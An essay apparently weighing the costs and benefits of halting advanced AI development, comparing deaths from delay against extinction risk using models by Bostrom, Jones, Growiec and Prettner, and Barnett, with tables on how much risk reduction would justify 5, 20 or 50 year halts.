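The strongest argument for hurrying is that people will die because of a delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day adds up to 310 million in five years, 1.2 billion in twenty and 3.1 billion in fifty, even without the expected rise as populations age. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) estimates that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during a decade's delay. That is too high, since only about 620 million people die in a decade at today's rate.

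The halt would not be responsible for all these deaths, because AI might never prevent some of them and existing medicine will prevent others. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths at today's rate, a twenty-year delay would lead to about 620 million additional deaths. By comparison, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. On a simple count of deaths, then, neither the risk nor the delay is negligible.

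The need for clinical trials matters less here than it seems. If a cure reaches patients fifteen years after AI arrives, a twenty-year halt still delays it by twenty years. The patients who miss it because of the halt are those who die between fifteen and thirty-five years from now.

Narrow medical AI could save some of these people, but Barnett doubts that it could save most of them, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. For example, more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which also needed an industry able to supply liquid helium. Barnett therefore expects general AI agents to do more for health than a system like AlphaFold, and thinks the same abilities make these agents useful and dangerous. But the MRI example also suggests that even very capable AI might not be able to cure aging until new industries are built.

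### Trading extinction risk for consumption

Economists have asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a planner who can use AI to speed up growth, but each year of use carries the same chance that everyone dies. The planner has to decide how long to keep using it.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. Using AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, because the gain in consumption then outweighs the risk of death. Say that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, a year of life will be worth ten years of consumption after 40 years. Society should stop using AI at that point, when the total risk of extinction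 has reached 33 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

The difference between these cases comes from the curvature of utility, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, every doubling adds the same amount, and there is no limit to how good life can get. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling. In Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the value of a year with consumption *C* is

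(*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ (theta) is the curvature and death is worth zero. At a curvature of 1.5, this equals 2 − 2/√*C*, which can never exceed 2. Someone who is already near 2 has almost nothing to gain from getting richer, but can still lose everything.

Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 30 percent a year after an AI takeover with 1.75 percent without one, and discount the future by 3 percent a year. They find that a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction, but only 0.28 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at 2. At 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because the expected benefits are infinite. They note that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1.

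The exact figures depend heavily on the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. The published thresholds imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, so an average American would still find life worth living with about a dollar a year to spend. The next table assumes that today's consumption is only 30 times that level.

| Curvature | Well-being today, as a share of the ceiling (47,000 times) | Risk accepted | Well-being today, as a share of the ceiling (30 times) | Risk accepted |
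|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ceiling | 45% | No ceiling | 70% |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 0.28% | 82% | 11% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 0.001% | 97% | 1.8% |

The accepted risk still drops sharply once the curvature exceeds 1, but 11 percent is close to the risk many people expect from AI, so the claim that ordinary risk aversion rules out dangerous AI is weaker than it seems. The argument for spending more on safety is stronger, because even at a curvature of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

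Cures from AI would also weaken the argument for caution, because an extra healthy decade is worth about as much to the rich as to the poor, while extra consumption may add little to a rich person's life. This is why Bostrom can reach such high thresholds for acceptable risk. He notes that the acceptable total risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also reduces deaths, and Growiec and Prettner agree that such a benefit would favor taking the risk.

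In a forum post, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses that make AI safer. The code at first missed some of the best solutions. After a correction in 2025, the results showed that a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions.

### Future generations

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that people who want as many good lives as possible should care more about safety than speed. Each year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of future lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, one percent of that future would be ten million years. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

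By this reasoning, the deaths and lost growth from a fifty-year halt hardly matter, but the halt must still lower AI risk enough to offset the danger from other causes during that time. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that danger is almost 5 percent.

Barnett rejects this way of reasoning. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, Barnett argues, so nobody should accept certain and massive harm now for the sake of benefits over billions of years. Barnett also argues that an AI that killed everyone could go on to build its own civilization and settle space, whereas an asteroid would leave a lifeless planet. Barnett still calls the death of eight billion people an absolute disaster.

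The first argument is somewhat persuasive against long chains of prediction, but the long-term effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict. If everyone dies, there will be no people in a million years, whereas the effects of a housing policy may fade within decades. The second argument relies on the kind of prediction that the first one rules out. Treating an AI civilization as a replacement for humanity means assuming that it would contain conscious beings living worthwhile lives. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological brains can have moral value, but even conscious machines might want things that humans would find worthless or terrible.

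Barnett also doubts that waiting makes AI much safer. Planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good reason to keep using AI during a halt. But engineers can study the wreckage after a plane crash, while no one would be left to learn from an AI system that had killed everyone.

### How much safety is a year of delay worth?

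Some people have said how large a cut in risk would justify a given delay, which makes their views easier to compare. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to reduce extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay for one point. His threshold could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points per year of delay.

One forum commenter would accept a year's delay if it cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Most of that threshold accounts for outside dangers, such as a war or pandemic that leaves AI development in worse hands. If deaths were the only cost of waiting, the commenter would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.002 points. Since about 0.7 percent of people die each year, this amounts to treating extinction as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. Another commenter thought governments would accept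 at most about 0.01 points of extra risk to get AI a year sooner.

Bostrom's basic model gives a much higher figure. At a 10 percent risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points. Using the actual death rate lowers this to about 0.6 points. The ten million years in *Astronomical Waste* imply that a cut of 0.0000001 points per year of delay would be enough.

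### Halts of 5, 20 and 50 years

The table shows how many percentage points a halt would have to cut from a 10 percent AI risk to be better than no halt. "Never" means the halt would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. The second row assumes that AI would prevent all deaths, and the two rows on consumption use Growiec and Prettner's assumptions.

| View | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
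|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of existing people (Bostrom's basic model) | Never | Never | Never |
| Every death counts equally, at today's death rate | 3.8 | Never | Never |
| Consumption, curvature 1 | 5.7 | Never | Never |
| Consumption, curvature 1.5 | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| Forum estimate of 0.1 points a year | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Future generations, other dangers of 0.1% a year | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
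| Future generations, no other dangers | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| *Cut achieved if AI risk falls by 5% a year* | *2.3* | *6.4* | *9.2* |

Given the figures in the last row, all three halts are unacceptable on the first three views and acceptable on the other four. The planner with a curvature of 1.5 finds a 10 percent risk far too high and would rather never build advanced AI than build it now, so that planner needs no cut in risk to accept a halt.

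A halt can be better than no halt and still last too long. Under the forum estimate, the best time to end it would be after about 31 years, almost the same as Binder's rule gives for a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If research reduced the risk by only 1 percent a year, the three halts would lower it by 0.5, 1.8 and 3.9 percentage points. Under the forum estimate, the two longer halts would then be worse than no halt, and the five-year halt would roughly break even.

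The views differ much less if the risk starts at 50 percent. If it then fell by 5 percent a year, it would be 11 percentage points lower after five years, 32 after twenty and 46 after fifty. Bostrom's basic model requires a reduction of 6 points to justify a five-year halt and 31 to justify a twenty-year one, so both are worthwhile, though the twenty-year halt only barely. A fifty-year halt is still not worthwhile in the model, because more than 70 percent of the people alive today would have died by then. On every other view in the table, even a fifty-year halt would be better than launching at once.
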